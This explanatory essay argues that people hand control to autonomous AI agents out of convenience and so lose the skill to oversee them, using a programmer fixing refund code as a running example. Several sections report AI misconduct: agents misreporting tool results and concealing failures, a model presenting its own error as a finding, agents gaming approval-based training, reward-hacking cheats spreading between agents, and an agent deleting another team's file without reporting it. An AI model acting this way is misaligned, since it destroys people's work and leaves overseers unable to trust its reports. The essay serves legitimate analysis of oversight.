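# The risk of handing control to autonomous AI instead of augmenting people

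## What handing over control and augmentation mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) can help a person with a task or do it in the person's place. A lawyer can ask a chatbot to point out the weak clauses in a contract. The lawyer can also have an autonomous agent draft the contract and send it to the client. An autonomous agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps and chooses its own actions with little human input. People hand over control when they let an AI system decide and act, without effective review, on a matter that a person used to decide. The alternative, usually called augmentation, is using AI so that the person stays in control and can do more.

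The case for worrying about handing control to AI consists of three claims: people tend to let AI act on its own because it is convenient, they then lose skill and the ability to oversee it, and developers and users could counter both effects by treating AI as augmentation. Each claim needs its own evidence. Usage records can show that people delegate more as they grow used to a system, but detecting lost skill requires testing people with the AI switched off. Even if the first two claims are true, augmentation might be a poor remedy. An interface that makes people think before they accept an answer does no good if they turn it off because it slows them down.

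### Giving control away

Much of the writing on "loss of control" concerns AI systems that evade or resist the people in charge of them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this active loss of control. It also describes a passive kind, in which people delegate important decisions to AI and oversight then lapses. This may happen because the decisions are too opaque, complex or fast to follow, or because people trust the system strongly and nothing obliges them to check it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) names competitive pressure as a cause alongside trust, so a firm could delegate despite its doubts because its rivals do.

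In the passive kind, the AI may be working exactly as its developer intended. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control even when no AI gains it. For example, a police force that replaces its older ways of identifying people with a biased facial recognition system perceives its surroundings less accurately and so controls them less well. *The AI risk repository* (2024) lists the loss of human agency and autonomy separately from overreliance, where users trust an AI beyond its actual abilities. The distinction is useful because people can also give up control to a system that deserves their trust.

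Active and passive loss of control can reinforce each other. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, ask how an agent whose objectives conflict with its user's might exploit the user's inattention to gradually win approval for riskier actions. Users who had fallen into the habit of carelessly approving a harmless agent's actions would be just as likely to approve a harmful agent's.

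### One programmer, five arrangements

Suppose a programmer has to fix the code that calculates refunds for an online shop. She could use AI for this in at least five ways.

A programmer repairing some code might ask a chatbot to explain it. She sets the goal, chooses every action, and writes the repair herself. The explanation may be wrong, but because she has to build on it, she has a fair chance of discovering the error when the repair doesn't behave as she expected.

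She might instead accept lines of code that her editor suggests as she types. She still decides the goal and the order of the work, while the AI proposes the content of each small step. She is the one who could notice a bad line, and she sees it while the surrounding code is fresh in her mind.

With an agent that asks before each action, her work changes more. She states the goal, and the agent decides which files to read, which function to change and which tests to run. She can catch an error before it takes effect, but to do so she must judge a step in a plan she didn't make, perhaps for the fiftieth time that afternoon.

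She might also leave the agent alone and review only the finished work. By then the agent has made all the intermediate choices, including some she didn't know about, such as whether to refund the full price to a customer who bought at a discount. She can notice a mistake in the final code if she reads it carefully and understands it. She will probably miss an action that left no trace in the code, such as copying customer records to an outside service, and it is too late for her to prevent it.

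Finally, she can let the agent repair the code and publish the change to the live shop without review. She may still have set the goal, or the agent may pick faults out of a queue of customer complaints and so also decide what is worth fixing. Nobody is looking for errors, so they are found only when a customer complains about a wrong refund or an accountant finds the gap months later.

The person keeps her say over the goal until almost the end of this series. She loses the choice of actions much earlier, and her chance of noticing an error shrinks with it, which may be why people can feel in charge of work they no longer follow. This is also why the word "effective" matters in the definition of handing over control. A programmer who approves each request without reading it has given up nearly as much control as one who lets the agent run, although she could start reading again at any time.

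### Levels of automation

Long before chatbots, Sheridan and Verplank devised a ten-level scale of automation for machines that people operate remotely under the sea, according to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026). The best-known refinement is *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). On the ten-level scale, the computer offers no help at the lowest level and decides everything, ignoring the human, at the highest. The 2000 model also splits work into four functions, each with its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, making a decision and carrying it out.

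When the programmer asks for an explanation, she automates much of the analysis and none of the deciding, so her work has no single level of automation. The split shows this difference, which a single ladder hides. Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". For example, the programmer who approves an agent's requests has stopped writing code, and her job is now to judge it.

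The 2025 scale from Feng and colleagues is specific to AI agents and ranks them by the role left to the user. An operator directs everything and calls on the agent when needed. A collaborator shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time. A consultant gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads, and may have no direct way to take over. The agent contacts an approver only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. An observer can read a log of the agent's activity and press an emergency off-switch. The two scales match the programmer's options roughly as follows.

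| Arrangement | Ten-level scale, for decisions and actions | Role in Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for an explanation | The human decides and acts (level 1) | Operator |
| Accepts suggested lines | The computer suggests one option (level 4) | Operator |
| Approves each action | The computer acts if the human approves (level 5) | Between operator and consultant |
| Reviews only the finished work | The computer acts, then informs the human (level 7) | Approver or observer |
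| Lets the agent run unreviewed | The computer acts and informs the human only if asked, or not at all (levels 8 to 10) | Observer |

The match is inexact in places. A programmer who approves every action is not an "approver" in the 2025 sense, because Feng and colleagues count even a very capable agent as having low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. A programmer who reviews the finished work and one who never looks at it may be using the same product with the same settings. The scale ranks products by what their design requires of the user, but these two programmers differ only in what they do after the agent has stopped. Feng and colleagues raise a version of this problem when they ask how designers can keep approval from becoming a rubber stamp.

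They mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can make a powerful agent stop and ask the user, or let a crude one run freely on a simple task. If they are right, better AI does not by itself force anyone down the programmer's list, and developers can still choose to augment people. They also allow that more autonomy may sometimes be better, because when the material is too complex for the user to follow, her interventions could introduce errors the agent would have avoided alone.

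### Oversight and the ways it fails

Human oversight means that a person monitors an AI system and can notice errors, intervene and reverse them. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), the European Union's AI Act expects people who oversee high-risk systems to be able to watch for anomalies, interpret outputs, stay alert to their own overreliance, and override or disregard what the system produces. The paper also points out that the user of an agent is usually its overseer. For example, a programmer who wants an agent to fix a problem with refunds by Friday is also responsible for questioning the fix.

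Several terms describe what can go wrong for the programmer. Cognitive offloading means moving mental work to an outside aid, such as a shopping list or an AI system, and is often sensible. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The programmer shows this bias if she accepts the agent's assurance that refunds now work although a test customer has just received more than he paid. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from approving many requests in a row. It can affect her even if she doesn't think highly of the agent. Fewer prompts might help if she is tired of them, but a programmer who trusts the agent too much would presumably approve the remaining ones without checking them.

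Deskilling means losing a skill, or never forming it, because a machine does the work that would exercise it. Mitchell and colleagues use the word for skills that waste away. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, also apply it to skills that people fail to acquire, which matters more for a trainee than for a programmer with twenty years of experience. They also include a loss of confidence. People who doubt their unaided judgment become less willing to overrule the machine, whether or not that judgment has declined.

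Buijsman and colleagues do not think every such loss is harmful. A coder who gets worse at coding alone may be no worse off if she codes better with AI than she ever did without it, much as most people have traded mental arithmetic for calculators. They worry more about people losing the ability to make decisions and to control their own values. The coder example supports delegation as long as the AI stays available and she does not have to check its code unaided.

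### Two meanings of augmentation

"AI augments programmers" can mean that programmers do better work while using AI, or that they become better programmers and stay better without it. In 1991, Salomon, Perkins and Globerson's *Partners in Cognition* called the first an effect *with* a technology and the second an effect *of* it. *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies* illustrates the difference with a metronome, which helps a pianist keep time while it ticks and may or may not leave the pianist with a better sense of rhythm. Salomon and colleagues held that both effects depend on the person's mindful engagement.

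Researchers therefore need to measure both assisted performance, which is how well a person does a task while the AI is available, and unassisted performance, which is how well the same person does it once the AI is removed. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a practical reason to measure both. An employer receives what the person and the AI produce together, so a test should observe that. But a person who cannot explain the product cannot correct or defend it, and only a test without the AI shows whether she understands what she handed in.

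Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, turn the distinction into arithmetic. Their index of joint gain compares the pair with whichever partner does better alone:

joint gain = (joint score − better solo score) ÷ better solo score

Suppose the programmer alone completes 50 repairs out of 100, the AI alone completes 70, and together they complete 77. The joint gain is (77 − 70) ÷ 70, or 0.1. A separate rate tracks her ability through periodic tests with the AI off:

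drift = (later unaided score − earlier unaided score) ÷ time between the tests

If her unaided score falls from 50 to 44 in six months, the drift is minus one repair a month, even though the pair still does better than either partner alone. Di Santi and Florida use the term "cognitive amplification" only when the joint gain is positive and her unaided ability holds steady or improves. This standard is stricter than most talk of augmentation implies. A pair that completed 65 repairs would far exceed her solo 50 but still fail to meet it, because the AI alone completes 70, and an employer who cared only about the number of repairs would do better to use the AI alone.

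Measuring the lasting effect is harder than the drift formula suggests. If the programmer drops from 77 repairs to 50 when the AI disappears, she has not necessarily lost anything, since she never could do 77 alone. In *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026) stress that worse results after a useful aid is removed are not in themselves evidence that the aid did damage. They also reject a plain before-and-after comparison, because people change through practice and experience whatever tools they use. Suppose a trainee's unaided score rises from 20 to 30 over a year of working with AI, so the drift is positive. If she would have reached 45 by practising without it, she has still suffered deskilling, of the kind where a skill never forms. The researchers therefore ask how a person's state after one history of AI use differs from her state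 after another, which may also include AI, used differently. That state includes her competence, reliance on AI, biases and ability to judge her own work, each of which may change in a different direction.

Studies of real AI conversations use the word augmentation in yet another way. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, classifies conversations in its Economic Index reports by the pattern of interaction. Under Anthropic's definition, a conversation counts as augmentation when the user learns something, works through a task in several rounds or gets feedback. Automation, in the summary by the news site The Decoder, means that the user delegates a task fully and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth. (In its ordinary sense, automation is having a machine complete a task with little or no input from the person, whether or not a conversation takes place.)

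These labels describe how much the person takes part in the conversation. They don't measure how well she performs with Claude's help or what she can do alone. Anthropic estimates success and time saved by having Claude answer questions about each conversation, but this doesn't test what the user can do without Claude. If the programmer asks for eight rounds of changes to the refund code and pastes in each version without reading it, her conversation looks like augmentation. A colleague's conversation looks like automation if he delegates the whole repair in one message, even if he then spends the afternoon reviewing the result line by line in his own editor.

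## Why convenience pushes people toward autonomous AI

Reviewing an agent's work line by line is tiring, and if the agent is good, the review usually finds no mistakes. A programmer who does it completes fewer fixes than a colleague who skips it. The company that sells the agent may also have made the review easy to skip. These pressures can lead people to hand over control even if nobody intends to.

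### The cost of mental effort

Psychologists long assumed that people avoid mental effort much as they avoid physical effort. *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand* (Kool, McGuire and colleagues, 2010) was an early direct test. In the first of its six experiments, 43 people each chose 500 times between two decks of cards on a screen. Each card showed a number, and people had to say whether it was less than five if it was blue, or whether it was even if it was purple. The colour matched the previous card's 90% of the time in one deck but only 10% of the time in the other, so people who chose the second deck had to keep switching between the two questions. Nobody told them about the difference. They chose the easier deck on 68% of trials, and 36 of the 43 chose it more often than the harder one.

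Kool and colleagues had told participants that the session would last an hour whatever they did, so they weren't choosing the easier deck to finish sooner. Nor were they just avoiding mistakes, since the fourteen people who made more errors on the easier deck still chose it 80% of the time. Twelve people who denied noticing any difference between the decks, even after hearing about it, also favoured the easier one. In a later experiment with about 800 people, *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance* found nearly the same preference, 65%.

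People will also give up rewards or accept pain to avoid thinking hard. In *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?*, participants gave up part of a reward to avoid a memory task, and they gave up more as the task got harder. *Forced choices reveal a trade-off between cognitive effort and physical pain* had people choose between a difficult memory task and painful heat. Even when the heat was set to feel like 80 on a 100-point pain scale, they chose the heat about 28% of the time.

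However, these laboratory tasks had little point beyond the experiment, and Kool's participants earned nothing extra for choosing the harder deck. *Modeling Dynamic Allocation of Effort in a Sequential Task Using Discounting Models* gives this as a reason to doubt that people avoid effort in general, and adds that people with more self-control avoid it less. Kool and colleagues themselves found that incentives affected how much participants avoided effort. People seem willing to make an effort if they expect enough in return. Someone deciding whether to check an AI's work likewise weighs the effort against the expected benefit.

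### When checking is worth it

Suppose an agent has repaired the refund code and the programmer can either read the repair through or publish it straight away. As a simple illustration, she gains from checking if

p × L × d > c

where p is the chance that the repair contains an error, L is the loss if the error gets through, d is the chance that she finds the error if she looks, and c is the effort of looking.

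Suppose a check takes her 2 minutes, an undetected error would lose her 60 minutes later, and checking catches half of all errors. If one repair in ten is wrong, checking saves her 0.1 × 60 × 0.5 = 3 minutes on average, more than the 2 minutes it takes. If one in fifty is wrong, it saves her only 0.6 minutes, so she does better to publish without checking. Checking breaks even at an error rate of about 6.7%, where it saves her 2 minutes on average.

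The effort of checking depends on how unpleasant it feels as well as how long it takes. If she dislikes reading someone else's code so much that 2 minutes feel like 4, she stops checking once the agent's error rate falls below about 13%, so she doesn't check an agent that gets one repair in ten wrong.

Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) discuss similar trade-offs, without a formula, in *Intelligent AI Delegation*. They suggest matching oversight to the task. A mathematical proof is easy to verify if software can check it, but open-ended research is hard to verify, so whoever delegates it must either oversee the agent closely or trust it a great deal. They also want stricter control over actions that people can't undo, such as deleting a database, than over drafting an email. They point out that in high-stakes work, monitoring an AI may cost so much that using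 a human is cheaper. If an agent saves a programmer an hour but she needs 90 minutes to check its work, she loses half an hour.

### Losses that the user doesn't feel

The programmer's 60 minutes may be a small part of the time lost to a faulty repair. Suppose the total is 600 minutes, most of it lost by customers who chase their refunds and support staff who answer them. At an error rate of 2%, a check saves 0.02 × 600 × 0.5 = 6 minutes across everyone affected, three times as long as the check takes. But it saves the programmer only 0.6 minutes, so she still has no selfish reason to do it. Between error rates of about 0.7% and 6.7%, checking saves the group time overall but takes the programmer longer than it saves her.

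A more reliable agent can therefore do more damage. When the agent's error rate is 7%, she checks its work and catches half of the errors, leaving an average loss of 21 minutes per repair. If the rate falls to 6%, checking is no longer worth her time, so she stops. Every error then gets through, and the average loss rises to 36 minutes. The error rate would have to fall to 3.5% to bring the loss back down to 21 minutes.

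She may also leave out the effect on her own skill. Reading code maintains her ability to do it, so each check has some value beyond the error it might catch. If that value were more than 1.4 minutes of her time, checking would be worthwhile even at a 2% error rate. But she spends the 2 minutes today, while the benefit is spread over years, and no single skipped check makes a difference she would notice.

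*The Comfort Trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people overlook this loss of skill because each hand-off saves time immediately and the work seems to be going well. They notice the loss only when the tool is unavailable. In the post's small model, delegation reduces a skill every day and practice restores part of it. With a delegation rate of 3% a day and a practice rate of 1%, the skill settles at about a quarter of its peak, and doubling the practice rate still leaves it below half. Those rates are assumptions, and an experienced programmer's skill may fade far more slowly.

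Still, even a partial loss would affect her next decision on whether to check. If her chance of finding an error falls from 0.5 to 0.3, a check at the 10% error rate saves 1.8 minutes instead of 3. That is less than the 2 minutes the check takes, so it is no longer worth doing, even though the agent has not improved.

### How useful tools become agents

So far the agent has stayed much the same while the user has changed how closely she watches it. Developers also change what they build, and one argument is that making a tool more useful tends to turn it into an agent.

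Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that advanced AI could remain a "tool" like Google Maps, which calculates and displays the best route but lets the driver decide whether to take it. An agent would calculate the best action and carry it out. Since most software separates calculating an action from carrying it out, Karnofsky thought developers could leave carrying it out to people.

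Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives two reasons why this arrangement would not last. First, people want results, and advice is only a means to them. A driver would rather arrive without having to drive than get excellent directions. Second, acting makes a system better at finding answers. A system that can choose which data to examine, how long to work on a problem and which experiment to run next will learn more than one that has to work with whatever it receives.

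Branwen adds a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always act like a tool by only giving answers. As Branwen acknowledges, this assumes that the agent has learned when to hold back. That is a large assumption in practice, because an agent that wrongly deletes a database does harm that a tool limited to giving advice could not do directly. The proof also concerns only the best possible agent, so it may not hold for the agents people can choose from now.

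*Cyborgism*, a post that mainly proposes using AI to augment people instead, gives a more concrete version. An engineer wants a missile to hit its target more often. She can shape it to reduce turbulence or build an aiming system with finer adjustments. Both make the missile more useful without giving it any control over where it goes. But she can't predict the wind or every vibration in flight, which limits how accurate aiming can be. To get past that limit, she installs a computer that corrects the missile's course on the way. The missile is now much more accurate, and it also pursues a goal by itself, even though she never set out to build an agent.

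The post contrasts this with Wikipedia, which can become more accurate and complete without becoming more like an agent, but says it is hard to imagine many other improvements of this kind. Even when a person does all the steering, it is tempting to record how she steers and train a system to do it for her.

It is unclear how far the missile example extends to other work. The missile steers itself because nobody on the ground can correct its course in time, but an agent repairing refund code could stop and ask. The engineer also still chooses the target, so she gives up control only over how the missile reaches it. The argument is most convincing where conditions change faster than a person can respond. Elsewhere, developers give agents more freedom because answering their questions is a nuisance, which is a weaker reason and one they could resist.

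*Tools want to become agents* suggests that even an AI restricted to giving advice could lead people to hand it control. If a manager asks it for the best plan that uses the resources she has, those resources include the AI itself, so the best plan may well put the AI in charge of carrying it out.

### Competition and defaults

A shop loses more from a faulty refund than the programmer does, which gives her employer a reason to correct her incentives, but the employer also has a reason to cut her review to save time. Branwen's argument about speed is based on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that as the other steps in a process get faster, the slowest step takes up a larger share of the total time. Suppose the agent takes 10 minutes to write a repair and the programmer takes 10 minutes to review it thoroughly. If a new agent writes the repair in 1 minute, the job takes 11 minutes, 10 of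 which are her review. A manager would then have to shorten the review to save much more time.

In high-frequency trading, firms compete to act within tiny fractions of a second, so no profitable firm could keep many people in the process. If a human overseer accounts for half of the delay in each decision, speeding up everything else can at most double the pace. Trading this fast also makes failures hard to stop. Branwen cites the trading firm Knight Capital as an example of how losses can mount before people work out what went wrong. A shortage of people can also limit oversight. According to Branwen, the US Air Force struggled to hire enough pilots to oversee its growing fleet of drones, and there were signs that the pilots it had were beginning to approve decisions without really checking them.

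People may also stop adding anything to what the AI can do alone. In "advanced chess", where a person and a chess program play as a team, human players once won games by choosing among the moves the program suggested. By around 2007, according to Branwen, teams were increasingly winning because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. Such a pair would have a negative joint gain on Di Santi and Florida's index. Removing the human then improves play, at least in a game where the result is clear within hours and a loss harms nobody else.

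A shop has neither advantage. Its customers can see how quickly it fixes problems but not whether anyone reviewed the fix, so a shop gets more credit for speed than for care. Branwen expects regulation and the fear of rare disasters to slow the move to agents in some fields without removing the pressure. Liability rules could reduce the pressure itself. If the shop had to compensate everyone for the full 600 minutes, it would benefit from a 2-minute check that saves 6 minutes on average.

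Companies that sell AI also push people toward autonomous systems. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, states that AI labs are making their systems more agent-like because users want it and it makes business sense. The launch page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* advertises that the model can take over "tedious tasks" such as filling out online forms, updating customer records and organising a calendar, and that it finishes computer tasks in about half the time of an earlier model. The page also reports that the model scored 72.6% on a test of such tasks, so its error rate is still far too high for people to stop checking its work.

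Vendors also choose what an agent does when the user has changed no settings. These defaults matter because changing them takes effort too, and because they affect how long checking takes. If the product shows every change beside the old code, checking may take 2 minutes. If the user has to open a separate window and search for the changes, it may take 4, and the programmer stops checking an agent that is wrong one time in ten. A vendor hears quickly from users who dislike interruptions, while the harm from an unreviewed error often falls on someone who isn't its customer. A notorious accident would hurt sales, which gives vendors some reason for caution. But such accidents are rare, and interruptions irritate users all the time, so defaults will probably drift toward fewer interruptions unless something prevents it.

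### More capable AI

AI developers are working to make errors less likely, and each improvement gives users less reason to check. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by "time horizon". A model with a time horizon of one hour succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that time horizons on its mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

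A model with a 27-hour horizon still fails half of the 27-hour tasks, so nobody should publish its work on them without reading it. The temptation to skip checking is stronger on shorter tasks. In March 2025 the best model failed about half of the one-hour tasks. Current models should fail far fewer of them, perhaps few enough that a sensible user stops checking. Longer tasks also produce more to read, so checking takes more effort even when it is clearly worthwhile.

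The trend is more certain than the individual time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that real work is much messier than METR's tasks. Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, Naam calculates that estimates based on METR's chart overstate the length of task that models complete 80% of the time by a factor of 33 at OpenAI and 41 at Google.

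In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested six models on its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. On average, GPT-6.2 Astra met 65% of that standard and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 met 82%. In research tasks, the models tended to stop at their first attempt and had trouble identifying the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans, which is a problem for anyone hoping to replace the human reviewer with another AI.

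An average of 65% does not mean that 65% of the work is done. In an earlier round of the tests, every output would have needed rejection or revision if an employee had submitted it. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), a report on that round, describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented the failures as a finding about the models it was testing, and a reader in a hurry might well have believed it.

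However, Epoch's results leave out basic chart-making. Hong and colleagues removed it from the tests because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The researchers expect staff to hand over more tasks as AI meets the standard for each. So Epoch can find that no model passes any task while its staff steadily delegate more work to AI, because the tests exclude tasks that models already do well enough.

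METR found a similar weakness in AI models' judgment. Its staff saw no use in any of the evaluations the models designed for them, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Errors are declining fastest in work that software can check, and people can often stop reading that work without much risk. A user who learns to trust an agent on such work may also trust its research summaries, where errors are more common and harder to see.

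### Laziness

A programmer who checks every repair at a 2% error rate spends 2 minutes each time to save an average of 0.6 minutes, so skipping the checks isn't necessarily lazy. She could use the time to test the part of the shop that handles payments. The study of about 800 people found that those with higher IQs were slightly more inclined to choose the easier option, which fits better with people saving their effort when it brings no benefit than with plain laziness.

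She can also stop checking too early by mistake. Suppose the agent gets 10% of repairs wrong, so she ought to check. She catches only half of the errors, so she sees mistakes in just 5% of repairs. That is below the 6.7% error rate that makes checking worthwhile, so she concludes that she can safely skip it. After that, she learns of errors only through complaints, and the agent seems more accurate than before.

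It is fair to call someone lazy for skipping a check they know is worth the effort, but not when the programmer has the numbers right and other people bear the loss. Over 1,000 repairs at a 2% error rate, she saves 2,000 minutes by not checking and loses 600 to errors that checking would have caught, a net saving of 1,400 minutes. Customers and support staff lose 5,400 minutes. Urging her to be more diligent means asking her to give up more than 23 hours for strangers. Her employer could pay her for that time, or the vendor could make the check quicker. If it took half a minute instead of two, checking would save her time even at a 2% error rate.

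## How lost skill weakens human oversight

Paying a programmer to check every repair is a waste of money if she can no longer recognise a bad one. The worry that automation takes this ability away from the people who supervise it is older than AI agents. The classic account, *Ironies of Automation* by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), discusses industrial plants and aircraft in which computers had taken over work from people.

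### The cases left for the operator

Bainbridge wrote that designers may see human operators as unreliable and try to remove them. But designers can automate only the tasks they know how to automate, so the operator still does the rest, which is usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

To take over, the operator needs skill at the controls. When experienced operators move a plant to a new level of output, they make few adjustments and the output changes smoothly. Beginners overcorrect, so the output swings above and below the target. This skill fades without use, and an expert who has spent years watching a screen may overcorrect like a beginner. If the output starts to swing, they can't easily tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or their own corrections. When an operator has to take over, something has probably already gone wrong, so the job calls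 for more skill than usual.

The operator also has to work out what the fault is. People recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and they learn to diagnose faults by trying things and seeing what happens, so lectures are a poor substitute. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation would have no chance to learn those skills. If a software firm's senior programmers learned to code before agents existed and its juniors did not, the firm may have the same problem without noticing it until the seniors retire.

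Watching is difficult too, because even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can do the job instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators write the readings in a log doesn't help much, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. A control system can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control.

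Bainbridge thought a more serious problem was that the operator is supposed to judge whether the computer is doing the job well, even though the company installed it because it does the job better than the operator. A person can't check its decisions as it makes them, because it works faster and takes more into account. The operator can only ask whether a decision seems acceptable, and the company may have bought the computer because it didn't trust that sort of judgment.

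Much of this applies to programmers. Losing manual skill matters less to a programmer than to a pilot, because she has no physical controls to operate and an agent can usually wait while she reads. But she does need to know the code and what the agent has just done to it. Plant operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the state of the process. A programmer who receives a request from an agent that has worked alone all morning has to work out the state of the code from scratch or approve the request without knowing it.

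Bainbridge argued mostly from general psychology and didn't measure how fast operators' skills decline. In one anecdote, managers at a plant had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process back to manual. This suggests that people don't always give up control willingly. Firms may do less to preserve skill than their workers would. Managers will find it easiest to cut training for the most successful automated systems, but Bainbridge's final irony is that these systems may need the greatest investment in training, because faults are too rare to give operators much practice.

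### Overseeing an agent

In 2026, Mitchell and colleagues applied Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and summed it up in the phrase "oversight degrades the overseer".

A plant operator watches fairly stable readings, many with a known target, but the user of an agent gets a stream of plans, reasoning, commands and messages between parts of the system faster than she can read it. For each request, she has to judge whether the step is correct, remember how it fits into a plan she didn't make and imagine what could go wrong, all while trying to do her own work. She may not be able to find the answers to some simple questions, such as why the agent changed its plan. She can't rely on the agent's account either, because agents sometimes invent tools that don't exist, misreport what a tool returned or conceal a failure. When several agents work together, one may fail to pass on something that another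 needs.

Mitchell and colleagues then describe how overseeing an agent makes the overseer worse at the job. The agent now does the searching and comparing that used to exercise her judgment. She knows the code less well because she didn't write it. Routine approvals encourage quick, habitual decisions, and people find it hard to switch to slower thinking in the middle of a task. So she relies on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests. These assumptions often hold, so she has little reason to drop them.

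The slogan covers both lapses of attention and loss of skill, which last for different lengths of time. A programmer who stops paying attention after a hundred approvals may be attentive again the next morning, but one who hasn't diagnosed a fault herself for two years won't recover the skill overnight. Bainbridge's argument depends mainly on the loss of skill.

### When approvals become training data

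Careless approvals could also change the agent. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and they often evaluate deployed agents partly by how often users disapprove of the results. Suppose the agent could submit the refund repair with or without a note saying that it couldn't test refunds on discounted orders. An alert reviewer prefers to have the note because it tells her where to look, but a tired reviewer is happier without it because she has fewer questions to deal with. If the developer treats approval as a sign of good work, training will teach the agent to leave such notes out. The next user then has even less reason to stop and think, so she approves more readily, and the developer may use her approvals in the next round of training.

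This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever developers reward approval and users approve without checking. Mitchell and colleagues add that an agent able to predict what its overseer won't inspect could choose plans and explanations that hide its misbehaviour.

The paper presents the loop as a possibility and doesn't show it running from start to finish in a real system. There is evidence for some of the links, such as users' tendency to prefer models that flatter them. Developers could break the loop by comparing approvals with an independent measure of how carefully users had checked.

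When a cheat is approved, other agents that see it can start cheating too, without any further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work, and some teammates had cheated to pass an automated check. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated as well. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of these agents cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen only an empty record.

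Vaid's results also show that careful approval has limits, because rejecting a cheat does not necessarily stop it from spreading. In experiments that changed only the label on the cheat, most agents copied it even when it was labeled "rejected". After an AI reviewer had turned a cheat down, 34% of agents still cheated. A programmer who rejects a cheat would probably also have to keep other agents from seeing it.

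### Fewer errors, weaker checks

A simple formula shows how a better agent and a worse reviewer can cancel each other out:

undetected errors = actions × error rate × share of errors missed

The numbers in this table are invented.

| Agent and reviewer | Actions | Error rate | Errors made | Share missed | Undetected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early agent, practised reviewer | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 20% | 20 |
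| Better agent, rusty reviewer | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 90% | 18 |
| Better agent, rusty reviewer, more work | 10,000 | 2% | 200 | 90% | 180 |
| Better agent, practised reviewer, more work | 10,000 | 2% | 200 | 20% | 40 |

The better agent makes a fifth as many errors per action, but almost as many get past the reviewer. Firms tend to give more work to a tool that seems reliable, and when this firm gives the agent ten times as much, 180 errors get through. A reviewer who had stayed in practice would have missed only 40, so lost skill accounts for the other 140.

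The out-of-practice reviewer is unlikely to notice the problem, because she catches only two errors in the first 1,000 actions she reviews, so the agent seems very accurate to her.

However, the same table also supports delegation. Per action, the better agent with the out-of-practice reviewer is slightly safer than the early agent with the practised one, since 1.8% of actions end in an undetected error instead of 2%. Even if the reviewer caught nothing, the rate would rise only to 2%, which matches the early agent's rate with the practised reviewer. A firm that gets ten times as much work done at the same quality may welcome the change. The total number of undetected errors matters more if the same few people have to fix them all, or if a single one could do irreversible damage. It also matters whether the remaining errors are as mild as those the better agent no longer makes.

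### Agents that cheat

Cheating by an AI agent is worse for a reviewer than an ordinary mistake, because it produces work that looks successful. For its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, the AI safety testing company Gray Swan gave each of 20 models tasks in 25 scenarios and measured the share of runs in which the agent cheated. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

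In one example, an agent had to free up space in file storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. A user who checked only the free space would have thought the job had gone well.

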